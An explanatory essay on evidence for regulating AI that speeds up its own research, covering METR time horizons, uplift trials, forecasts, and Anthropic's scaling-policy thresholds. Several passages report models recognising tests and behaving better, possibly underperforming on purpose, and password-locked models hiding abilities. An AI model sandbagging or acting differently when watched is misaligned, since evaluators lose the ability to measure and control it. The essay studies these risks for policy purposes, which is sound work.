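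For a threshold like Anthropic's, which is a doubling of the pace of progress, selective disclosure and the lack of precedent are probably the most serious of these problems. But bias can also make AI look more powerful than it is. A company that is raising money has a reason to exaggerate how quickly its models are improving, and a researcher who studies catastrophic risks has a reason to find them. So these biases are a good reason for independent checks, but they don't show whether current estimates of the danger are too low.

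To produce better evidence, Casper and colleagues propose fifteen regulatory goals. They compared the policies of seven jurisdictions in February 2025, with these results:

| Goal | In place | Partly in place or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Government institutes that study AI risks | Canada, EU, South Korea, UK, US | Brazil, China |
| Registration of frontier models, released or not | China, EU, South Korea | US |
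| Documents on intended behaviour and basic facts such as scale | EU | Brazil, Canada, China, South Korea |
| Internal risk assessments | Brazil, EU, South Korea | Canada, China |
| Independent risk assessments | None | China, EU, South Korea |
| Plans to reduce risks to society | EU | Brazil, China, South Korea |
| Reports on use and effects after release | EU | None |
| Documents on security measures | EU | China |
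| Documents on computing power | None | EU, US |
| Documents on shutdown procedures | Brazil | Canada, EU |
| Access to these documents for regulators and, with redactions, the public | None | Canada, China, EU, South Korea |
| Power for courts to compare a developer's documents with its peers' | None | None |
| Labels on AI-generated content | China | EU, South Korea |
| Protection for whistleblowers | China, EU | None |
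| Incident reports | Brazil, EU | None |

The EU had nine of the fifteen fully in place, and no other jurisdiction had more than three. Brazil's total is too high because Casper and colleagues treated its AI bill as enacted when only the Senate had passed it.

Most of the goals require developers to keep written records. Lawyers often advise companies not to record dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the documents in court. Without a legal duty to keep records, a careful company may avoid creating the evidence that a regulator would need. If every developer had to keep such records and courts could compare them, a company whose precautions fell short of its competitors' would also look bad.

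Casper and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that the rules would burden developers. They reply that the leading companies have already promised to do some of the most demanding things on the list. The second is that the information would lead to stricter rules later. They reply that this would happen because the evidence had persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. Both replies are reasonable, although the first is less convincing for a small developer that has made no such promises.

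Casper and colleagues designed their list of fifteen goals to apply to any risk, so none of the goals specifically requires a company to report how much AI is speeding up its own research. Internal risk assessments and records of computing power might give some indication, but a regulator worried about a takeoff would need to ask for the figure directly.

### Does the history of tobacco and fossil fuels apply?

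Casper and colleagues compare some calls for more evidence with the tactics of industries that delayed regulation by emphasising doubt. They quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should act on smoking only with "reasonably positive evidence," and the physicist Fred Singer, who wrote in 1990 that climate science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action." They place these alongside a similar-sounding 2024 letter in which Lofgren and other members of Congress argued that current evidence didn't justify SB 1047's precautions.

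Nobody has data on an AI takeoff comparable to what was known about tobacco. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by the American Cancer Society that by 1954 had found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. Researchers could count the deaths, and the companies' own research confirmed the harm. The tobacco case is good evidence that companies may hide what they know, but it isn't evidence that AI companies have anything to hide. Bommasani and colleagues explicitly don't assume that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco companies.

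Fossil fuels make a closer comparison, because the worst harm was still to come. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute predicted that carbon dioxide levels could rise 25% by 2000 and warned of melting ice caps. ExxonMobil's scientists later modelled global warming with considerable accuracy while the company publicly stressed the uncertainty. The ozone layer may be closer still, since scientists predicted the damage before anyone detected it. In both cases, though, the predictions rested on well-tested physics and chemistry. Bommasani and colleagues rightly argue that we needn't watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do extensive harm, but we know this because we understand the physics. Models of an AI takeoff don't yet have that kind of support.

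Tobacco and fossil fuels are also a biased sample, because they are famous for warnings that turned out to be right. In the winter of 1976, a new strain of swine flu infected about 230 soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one. Scientists feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and in March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when the government suspended the programme because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a sometimes fatal form of paralysis. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine caused roughly one extra case of the syndrome per 100,000 people vaccinated.

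Preparing for a pandemic was still reasonable, given the harm it might have done. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) criticised officials for deciding more than they had to and for not planning when to reconsider. The government could have made the vaccine in the spring, stored it, and begun vaccinating only if the virus appeared again. To its credit, it monitored the people it vaccinated, which is how it discovered the paralysis. The case therefore counts against large early commitments but in favour of Casper and colleagues' process rules, which can expose a false alarm as well as a real danger.

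### What California's experts recommended

Several signatories of the 2024 call for a high evidentiary standard, including Li, worked on the California report, which supports acting on incomplete evidence more readily than the call did. Besides observed harms, Bommasani and colleagues accept historical comparisons, modelling, simulations and tests in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. They also list developments since the veto. For example, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test, and some models could often detect when they were being tested.

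Their example of a missed opportunity is the early internet. Its designers built it for a small community of trusted users, and researchers were warning about weak security by the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student released a program that spread out of his control and reached 5–10% of all connected machines within a day. Officials prosecuted him but didn't fix the underlying weaknesses, which were very hard to remove by the time the internet became commercial.

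To produce evidence, Bommasani and colleagues recommend that companies disclose more about their data, safety practices, testing and effects on society. They also recommend legal protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test models in good faith. A reporting system would collect cases of harm after release and pass them to agencies that may already have the power to respond.

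Most of this is also on Casper and colleagues' list. The two groups differ mainly in how far they trust companies and where they would start. Bommasani and colleagues want to use industry expertise and verify it, and they advise policymakers to focus on marginal risk. Casper and colleagues would impose process rules before anyone knows which risks matter, and they defend thresholds based on computing power as possibly the only workable ones until governments can evaluate models well. They argue that a company wrongly covered by such a threshold would only have to do some extra paperwork.

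For automated research, Casper and colleagues' approach seems better. Marginal risk is a useful idea when someone could find the same dangerous information with a search engine. But no earlier tool could run a research programme by itself, so comparing AI with earlier tools won't help much. Governments lack data from inside the companies, and they can require it without first estimating the risk.

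### Will there be an alarm?

Waiting makes more sense if some future event will convince nearly everyone that the danger is real. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that no such event will come before AI can match people at almost any intellectual task. He began with a psychology experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where people were filling in forms. 75% of those who were alone reported the smoke, but only 10% did so when they were with two actors who ignored it. The actors seemed calm, so most participants stayed put.

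Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. AI progress produces many warning signs but no shared signal of this kind. People also cannot rely on experts to recognise when the technology is close. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that human flight was fifty years away, then flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he built the first reactor. Since even inventors can be this wrong, Yudkowsky concluded, people who wait for general agreement will still be waiting when the technology arrives.

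Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that Eliezer Yudkowsky had overstated the importance of fire alarms. People often ignore real fire alarms, and they often leave buildings when no alarm has sounded. Societies have also responded to other large dangers as evidence accumulated, without a single decisive event. Grace agreed that fear of embarrassment can keep a group from acting, but thought that people could address that fear directly, for example by making it more normal to voice concern.

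Events since 2025 support Grace on narrow capabilities. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them, and other developers took similar precautions over biological weapons that year. They acted without waiting for the whole field to agree that the danger was real. They had already set out in their policies what they would do, which removed much of the awkwardness of being the first to react.

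On AI in general, Yudkowsky's prediction has held up better. In 2025 AI systems earned gold-medal scores on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which many people might once have named as the moment to worry. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still considered everything from a plateau to dramatic acceleration plausible by 2030. METR's latest time horizons and Anthropic's statement to investors have since made a plateau look much less likely. But people still disagree about whether a takeoff is coming, and Anthropic has found that its thresholds did not create agreement. A future event could still prove Yudkowsky wrong, but it would be risky for a government to plan on one.

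### When the evidence stays ambiguous

Most people in this dispute, except Casado, could support rules meant mainly to produce evidence. In September 2025, Newsom signed a law of roughly this kind, also written by Wiener. Such rules can help sceptics as much as anyone, since good data might show that the danger is small.

But suppose a regulator has all fifteen of Casper and colleagues' rules in force and also requires reports on automated research. A developer reports that its progress has sped up by somewhere between 50% and 150%. Its staff disagree about how much of this is due to AI, and an outside assessor can't say whether the acceleration will continue. The regulator has all the available evidence, but the rules don't specify whether to order a halt, require stronger safeguards or do nothing. The blueprint that Bommasani and colleagues proposed in 2024 could fill this gap, but only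 if it included a response for inconclusive findings as well as clear ones.

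## What evidence can stand in for a direct test?

A regulator who can't test directly for a coming takeoff has to rely on indirect evidence, such as the length of task that models can complete, how much they speed up their users, or what forecasters expect. The value of each kind of evidence depends on how closely it is connected to takeoff.

### Benchmarks and time horizons

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Testers can run one quickly on a new model and compare the result with older models, but they can't tell from a score of 70% which real jobs the model could do. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with others at METR, devised the time horizon to make scores easier to interpret. They timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks and ran the models on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model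 completes with a 50% success rate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in March 2025, it was about 50 minutes.

The version of the test that METR used until May 2026 had 228 tasks, each with a program that scores the answer. As Fithian explains, METR typically timed about four software engineers on each task. For 29% of the tasks METR had no valid measurement, sometimes because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's figure instead. Each AI system then attempted the tasks, usually several times. METR fits a curve to each system's results, using the equation

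log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t),

where t is the time a task takes a person, p is the probability that the system completes it, and the first logarithm is natural. A higher β means that success falls off more steeply as tasks get longer. For a given β, a higher α means a more capable system. At 50% success the left-hand side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β).

As an invented example, suppose that t is in minutes, α is 6.4 and β is 0.6. The 50% horizon is then about 27 hours, the 80% horizon about five and a half hours, and the 98% horizon only 18 minutes. A company with these results still couldn't give the system three days of work and leave it unsupervised. The ratios between the three horizons depend entirely on β, and any such curve is less trustworthy far from its midpoint.

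The curves don't use systems' release dates, so the exponential growth in horizons is a pattern in the results and is not built into the method.

By early 2026 METR was running out of tasks that models failed, and it had little human data on the longest ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The newsletter Understanding AI noted that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and quoted METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

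In their 20 November update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that take people far longer, and open-ended tasks that require judgement. The 27-hour horizons come from the new tasks with checkable answers. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people who attempted the coding and optimisation tasks.

Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement, although they are improving there too. When asked to design a new AI evaluation, they produced nothing that METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

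The update's title describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure," and one likely reason is how long it takes to time people on the tasks. One proposal is to halt when the time horizon passes two months, or about 340 working hours. To place a model at that level, METR would need some tasks that take people at least that long. If four people attempted each of thirty such tasks, at two months per attempt, the work would total 20 years. Even if all 120 attempts ran at once, horizons would rise by nearly half before they finished.

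At the November pace, the best public models would pass a two-month horizon around the end of 2027. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people's times would move today's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would shift the date by only about four months.

A bigger risk is assuming that progress on one kind of task extends to others. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, but these measures mostly covered programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, which suits reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for correct results. There is no such check for whether a research direction is a good choice, and finding out may take months. A rising time horizon is therefore good evidence that AI can take over more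 coding, but weaker evidence that it can run a research programme.

### Uplift trials

An uplift trial measures what people achieve with AI's help. Researchers randomly choose who may use AI, or on which tasks, so a large difference in results is probably due to the AI.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial, run in a laboratory in summer 2025. It gave 153 novices a set of tasks resembling the steps needed to produce a virus from genetic material. About half could use AI models, and the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but none of these differences was statistically significant.

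Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a small hindrance and a substantial benefit. Only nine people completed the core sequence, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect on that outcome. It was still a useful check on benchmarks, since OpenAI's o3 had outperformed most expert virologists on a test that same year. But it is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

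In its first trial with software developers, in early 2025, METR had 16 experienced developers work on projects they knew well and decided at random whether they could use AI on each of 246 tasks. The developers took 19% longer when they could use it. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

People misjudge their own speed-up partly because they never see how long the same task would have taken without AI. They may also mistake less effort for less time, since writing a prompt and waiting for an answer can feel easier than writing code, even if checking and correcting the answer takes longer. A few impressive successes are easier to remember than many short delays. Surveys that ask staff how much AI speeds them up, such as the one Anthropic has used, therefore need support from other evidence.

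METR's follow-up study did not reproduce the early slowdown. It began in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

The true speed-up was probably larger. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the trial, because they expected AI to speed up that work. Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on seven of a developer's ten equally long tasks and 50% on the other three. The average saving is 18.5%, but a trial that leaves out those three would find only 5%. Many developers had also begun to run AI agents on several tasks at once, so the time each task took no longer reflected how much work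 they got done.

METR now considers this trial design unreliable and is exploring alternatives, such as automated analysis of the records that coding agents leave. The design becomes less reliable as AI becomes more useful, because fewer people will agree to work without it. Even a perfect trial would measure only how much today's models help people with particular tasks. If AI agents eventually do most of the research themselves, a trial will have few people left whose speed-up it could measure.

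### Expert forecasts

Forecasters can make predictions about a capability that doesn't exist yet, but their recent record on AI is mixed. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions by AI researchers, company leaders, the public and superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The table shows some of the results, including two of Todd's own forecasts.

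| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
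| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

Company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they expected to happen within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

Todd gives two main reasons for underestimating progress. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the faster and slower trends. Todd also misread how benchmark scores rise. When scores are low, going from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a small early gain can signal a large one to come.

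The scorecard may exaggerate how much forecasters underestimated AI progress. In October, a forecast for the end of 2026 could already have proved too low, but nobody could yet be sure that one was too high. Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion may turn out to be too high. The errors also aren't independent, because faster AI progress would affect most of these questions at once. Forecasters did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath, where the result was 40.7%. The clear miss was Cybench, a hacking benchmark, where the median was 20 percentage points too low.

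Forecasts can be hard to score when the tests change. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March, Cotra considered this much too conservative because METR had already estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). But in November, METR reported 27 hours on harder tasks, which is close to the original prediction.

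These results are a reason to allow for forecasts predicting capabilities too late, but not to ignore forecasts. Suppose forecasters give a capability a 10% chance of arriving in any given year. If progress is twice as fast as they assume, the chance of it arriving within one year is the 19% they would give for two. With the invented figures used earlier, a halt breaks even at 20%, so this correction would almost justify one.

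AI may soon make good forecasts much cheaper. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions. It is less clear how well they handle conditional questions, which ask how one event would change the chance of another. A regulator would need to ask, for example, how much doubling the pace of research would raise the chance of a takeoff. Neither people nor AI systems have a track record on that question, but their forecasts can still provide a starting probability, which a test result can then raise or lower.

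### Why a clean result is weak evidence

Suppose a test detects a dangerous capability in 80% of the models that have it and clears 90% of the models that lack it. If 100 of 1,000 models have the capability, the test misses 20 of them and clears 810 of the other 900. Of the 830 models with a clean result, 20 have the capability, so a clean result reduces the probability that a model has it from 10% to 2.4%.

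If 30% of the models have the capability, the test misses 60 and correctly clears 630. A model with a clean result then has a 60/690, or 8.7%, chance of having the capability. A regulator who requires a probability below 5% could accept the first model but not the second, although both got the same result. With this test, a clean result meets the 5% standard only if the starting probability is below about 19%.

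The table also shows what happens if the test detects the capability only 60% of the time.

| Starting probability | After a clean result, 80% detection | After a clean result, 60% detection | After a positive result, 80% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2% | 2.3% | 29.6% |
| 10% | 2.4% | 4.7% | 47.1% |
| 30% | 8.7% | 16% | 77.4% |
| 50% | 18.2% | 30.8% | 88.9% |

Poor elicitation is one reason a test may miss a model's capabilities. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) studied techniques such as better prompting and access to tools. They found that most of these techniques improved benchmark results as much as increasing training computation more than fivefold would have. A developer that tests a model without such techniques may clear it and miss a capability that users later discover.

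AI systems typically recognise tests, and METR reports that they can and do behave better as a result. This mainly affects tests of how a model chooses to act, but a capable model might also deliberately do badly on a test of what it can do. If there were a one-in-four chance of this, and the test detected nothing when it happened, an 80% detection rate would fall to the 60% in the table. METR has improved its automated monitors for cheating and deliberate underperformance, but they need to catch even the models that hide this behaviour best.

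Saturated benchmarks can lead testers to underestimate how much a new model has improved. If one model scores 95% and its successor scores 96%, the successor could still be far more capable, because the benchmark may have no tasks hard enough to show the difference.

A second test helps most when it fails for different reasons than the first. If the two tests' errors were independent, two clean results would reduce the probability that a model is dangerous from 30% to about 2%. But if the second test caught only half of the dangerous models the first had missed, the probability would still be just over 5%. Repeating a test with the same weak prompts may add almost nothing.

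Nobody can directly measure the 80% for a capability that no model has yet had. Researchers can instead plant a known ability in a model, hide it, and see whether testers find it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) did this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by training models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the hidden ability. This is encouraging for known skills, but testers may have no good demonstrations of a skill beyond anything people or AI systems have done.

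### Does a precursor predict the danger?

A precursor is useful only if it appears early enough. If safeguards take six months to build and time horizons double every 3.6 months, horizons will more than triple in that time. A developer using time horizons as a precursor would therefore have to start building safeguards when horizons are less than a third of the level it considers dangerous. It should also be hard for the dangerous capability to arrive without the precursor. A test of research judgement could miss the danger if AI sped up research by running vast numbers of experiments with little judgement about which to try.

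The best evidence for a precursor would be a series of successful predictions about different models. Two things that both rise over time will appear related even if neither affects the other, so the evidence would be more convincing if, among models available at the same time, those with longer time horizons also sped up research more. Neither of METR's developer trials was designed to compare models in this way. The relationship would also have to hold when developers train their models to do well on the precursor.

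Fithian found that the time a task takes people is generally a good guide to how hard it is for AI, except for tasks that take between 2 and 30 minutes. This supports using the time horizon to summarize performance on METR's tasks. The time horizon's link to ordinary work looks weaker, because Naam found a large gap between horizons extrapolated from benchmarks and those from companies' internal use. AI may therefore reach a long horizon on a benchmark well before it shows the same ability in everyday research, which would make a long benchmark horizon an early warning but also a source of false alarms.

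Some evidence links longer time horizons to faster work. In early 2025, when the best horizons were around an hour, AI slowed down the developers in METR's trial. By early 2026, with horizons several times longer, it probably sped them up. In November, Newsroom America reported METR's finding that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. We would expect this order if horizons predict acceleration, but these are three observations of different people doing different work.

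Nobody has observed the last step, from faster research to a takeoff, but developers could test the earlier steps by recording, before each new model goes into use, how much they expect it to speed up their research given its time horizon. If the predictions kept failing, regulators would have good reason to choose a different precursor.

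## What happened when Anthropic's models approached their thresholds?

When Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces, and the policy's thresholds described abilities that no model had. Since 2025, the company has had to decide whether its models have crossed them, first for biological weapons and then for automated research. These decisions are unusually well documented because Anthropic logs every revision of the policy and has let METR examine some of its private evidence.

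### Safeguards without proof of danger

Anthropic originally sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It designed ASL-3 mainly to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. It left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them.

Under the policy in force in late May 2025, Anthropic could deploy a model with the weaker ASL-2 safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A model that had passed a threshold needed ASL-3 and a follow-up assessment to confirm that nothing stricter was required. This was a rule-out standard, so Anthropic activated ASL-3 when it couldn't tell whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the biology threshold. ASL-3 safeguards include security against theft of the model and classifiers, programs that screen users'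 requests and the model's answers for dangerous content.

Anthropic later reported that it had introduced ASL-3 at a reasonable cost, so doing so made sense even if the probability that a model had crossed the threshold was low.

Anthropic also loosened the ASL-3 security standard that month. Version 2.2 of the policy, effective 14 May, no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or any insiders working for a state. The previous version had exempted only "highly sophisticated" insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the biology danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) was more likely than theft to lead to this. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic relaxed the requirement in the same month it first had to meet it.

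By February 2026 Anthropic's models were in what the company called a "zone of ambiguity." They passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported an extensive trial in a physical laboratory, but the results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

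Anthropic could use the rule-out standard to decide its own response to this ambiguity, but the ambiguity was a serious problem for persuading others. The company had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would help persuade governments and other developers to act as well. Instead, it found that its "internal uncertainty translates into a weak external case." Anthropic had promised to act if it couldn't rule out that a model had reached a threshold, but a competitor that has made no such promise can reasonably ask for stronger evidence.

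Activating the safeguards didn't guarantee that they worked. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says Anthropic disclosed that it had missed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. Developers therefore need continuing evidence about their safeguards as well as their models.

### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a comprehensive rewrite, version 3.0. Under the original, Anthropic had committed to stop developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains.

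The new version lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of its competitors, and separately lists those it thinks the whole industry should adopt but doesn't promise to adopt alone. For automated research, the industry list includes security that could withstand well-resourced attackers, and controls that even a developer's chief executive couldn't get around. Anthropic's own list includes ambitious research projects on security, and complete logs of its critical development work, which AI would search for signs of trouble.

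Anthropic also began publishing Risk Reports every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose public goals are not "hard commitments." It now sets out what a developer should be able to argue convincingly about the risk, rather than specifying in advance which safeguards future models would need, as it did before.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. The zone of ambiguity had weakened the public case for action, American politics had turned against regulation, and no single company could easily meet the requirements at the higher levels. For example, the research organisation RAND had described its highest security standard as "currently not possible." Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the levels' purpose. It also argued that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest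 protections would set the pace of development.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has a model past the research threshold, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close to having one. The delay ends if Anthropic loses its lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic must then match them. Both conditions require good evidence about other companies' unreleased work. Doubts about competitors therefore leave Anthropic free to continue, whereas under the original policy doubts about its own model counted in favour of caution.

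Critics have a strong case that Anthropic broke a commitment. The original promise made no exception for competition, and such a promise is meant to hold even when keeping it becomes difficult. Anthropic withdrew it after concluding that the higher levels might be impossible to reach alone. But Anthropic had always said that it would revise the policy, it published the change and its reasons, and it says it added the relevant safeguards whenever it was unsure about a threshold. Anthropic therefore seems to have withdrawn the promise rather than violated it. That difference matters little to anyone who had counted on the promise, such as a legislator who thought that company policies made a law less urgent.

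### The research threshold's changing wording

Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research repeatedly between 2024 and 2026. The table summarises the wordings recorded in its revision logs.

| Version | What would meet the threshold | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | AI that can "significantly advance AI development" | A case that the model is well short of this |
| 2.1, March 2025 | First level: fully automating "entry-level AI research work." Second level: "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | A comparison with junior staff for the first level, and growth in effective computing power for the second |
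| 3.0, February 2026 | AI that can "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | A comparison with a fixed period |
| 3.1, April 2026 | "Doubling the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities" | A measure of overall capability |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Replacing the whole research and engineering staff, or double the pace expected, and the fastest sustained, without much help from AI | A historical comparison, an estimate of progress without AI, a plausible cause and a forecast |

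The entry-level test was the easiest to understand, since researchers could compare the model with junior colleagues, but it was still hard to apply. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't meet the test, but based this decision on judgments that it considered too subjective. Anthropic had already promised a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so it published one for Opus 4.6 without needing to settle the question. As with biology, it took a fairly easy precaution instead of waiting for proof.

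By July, the threshold had risen from a model that could replace an entry-level researcher to one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers. The new threshold is much closer to the danger, so it gives less warning. Anthropic acknowledges in the same text that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure.

The April revision made the threshold harder to meet by clarifying that a doubling of researchers' productivity wouldn't be enough. The change also meant that Anthropic had to measure what its models could do overall, and couldn't rely on asking staff how much faster they worked.

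In July, Anthropic considered a less obvious case, in which good ideas are running out and progress would have fallen to half its old pace, but AI doubles it, so the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't meet the threshold, because the trend might continue rather than accelerate. This fits the threshold's purpose, which is to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, but it means that AI could be doing much of the work of research without meeting the threshold.

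The July version also requires a comparison with the fastest pace Anthropic has observed over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. This prevents an unusually slow period from making ordinary progress look dramatic. The required evidence now includes a forecast of whether the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

The burden of proof also changed. In 2024, Anthropic had to show that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold. Under the July wording, it considers the threshold met "if we determine" that one of the conditions holds. This is closer to a rule-in standard, although it requires only a plausible link to automation.

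The July version took effect on the 8th, a week before the date on which Anthropic's next Risk Report would assess its models. Anthropic attributed the change to issues that had come up in discussion, and the timing doesn't prove otherwise. Still, a developer that changes a threshold so soon before applying it should also publish the result under the old wording.

### What METR made of the February report

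In its first Risk Report, published in February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed that argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, but found Anthropic's evidence for it inadequate.

METR mainly objected to a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. Too few people took part, the questions allowed only coarse answers, and the framing could have influenced the responses. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR's own developer trials had already shown that people are bad at judging their own speed-up.

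A single answer can matter in a small survey. Suppose a company asks 20 randomly chosen employees whether a model could replace a junior colleague, and all 20 say no. The share of all staff who would say yes could still be as high as 14%, at a 95% confidence level. If one of the 20 had instead left the question blank but would have said yes, the upper limit would be about 22%.

METR also found a gap in the argument. Anthropic had focused on whether AI could fully automate research, but well before that point AI could substantially speed up research, which could also be dangerous. METR recommended larger surveys with more detailed answers, as well as other measurements that would show a change earlier.

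Based on the February evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because, since the model's release, METR had run its own tests on the model and nobody had publicly reported that the model was automating research in any important field. This is good evidence that Opus 4.6 was safe in this respect, but most of it wasn't available when Anthropic decided whether to release the model. If a model had been dangerous, the same method would have revealed the danger only after release.

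### Public and private estimates in August

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code it merged into its products and internal systems. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, partly because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

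The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

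METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought "about two" would have been a more informative description than "less than two". That seems right, because over a year the gap between 1.97 and 2 amounts to about eleven days of ordinary progress. A reader of the public version could have imagined a figure of 1.3, and could not have known that Anthropic thought the acceleration might have passed two.

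A numerical threshold encourages this kind of reporting because the answer can only be yes or no. Estimates of 1.97 and 1.3 both become "no." Anthropic could have avoided this by publishing its central estimate and range.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly urged AI developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) points out that METR was inside the company at the time, studying how fast those improvements had become.

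### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published the results on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of AI, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

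Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, although it did see test scores for some of the unreleased models.

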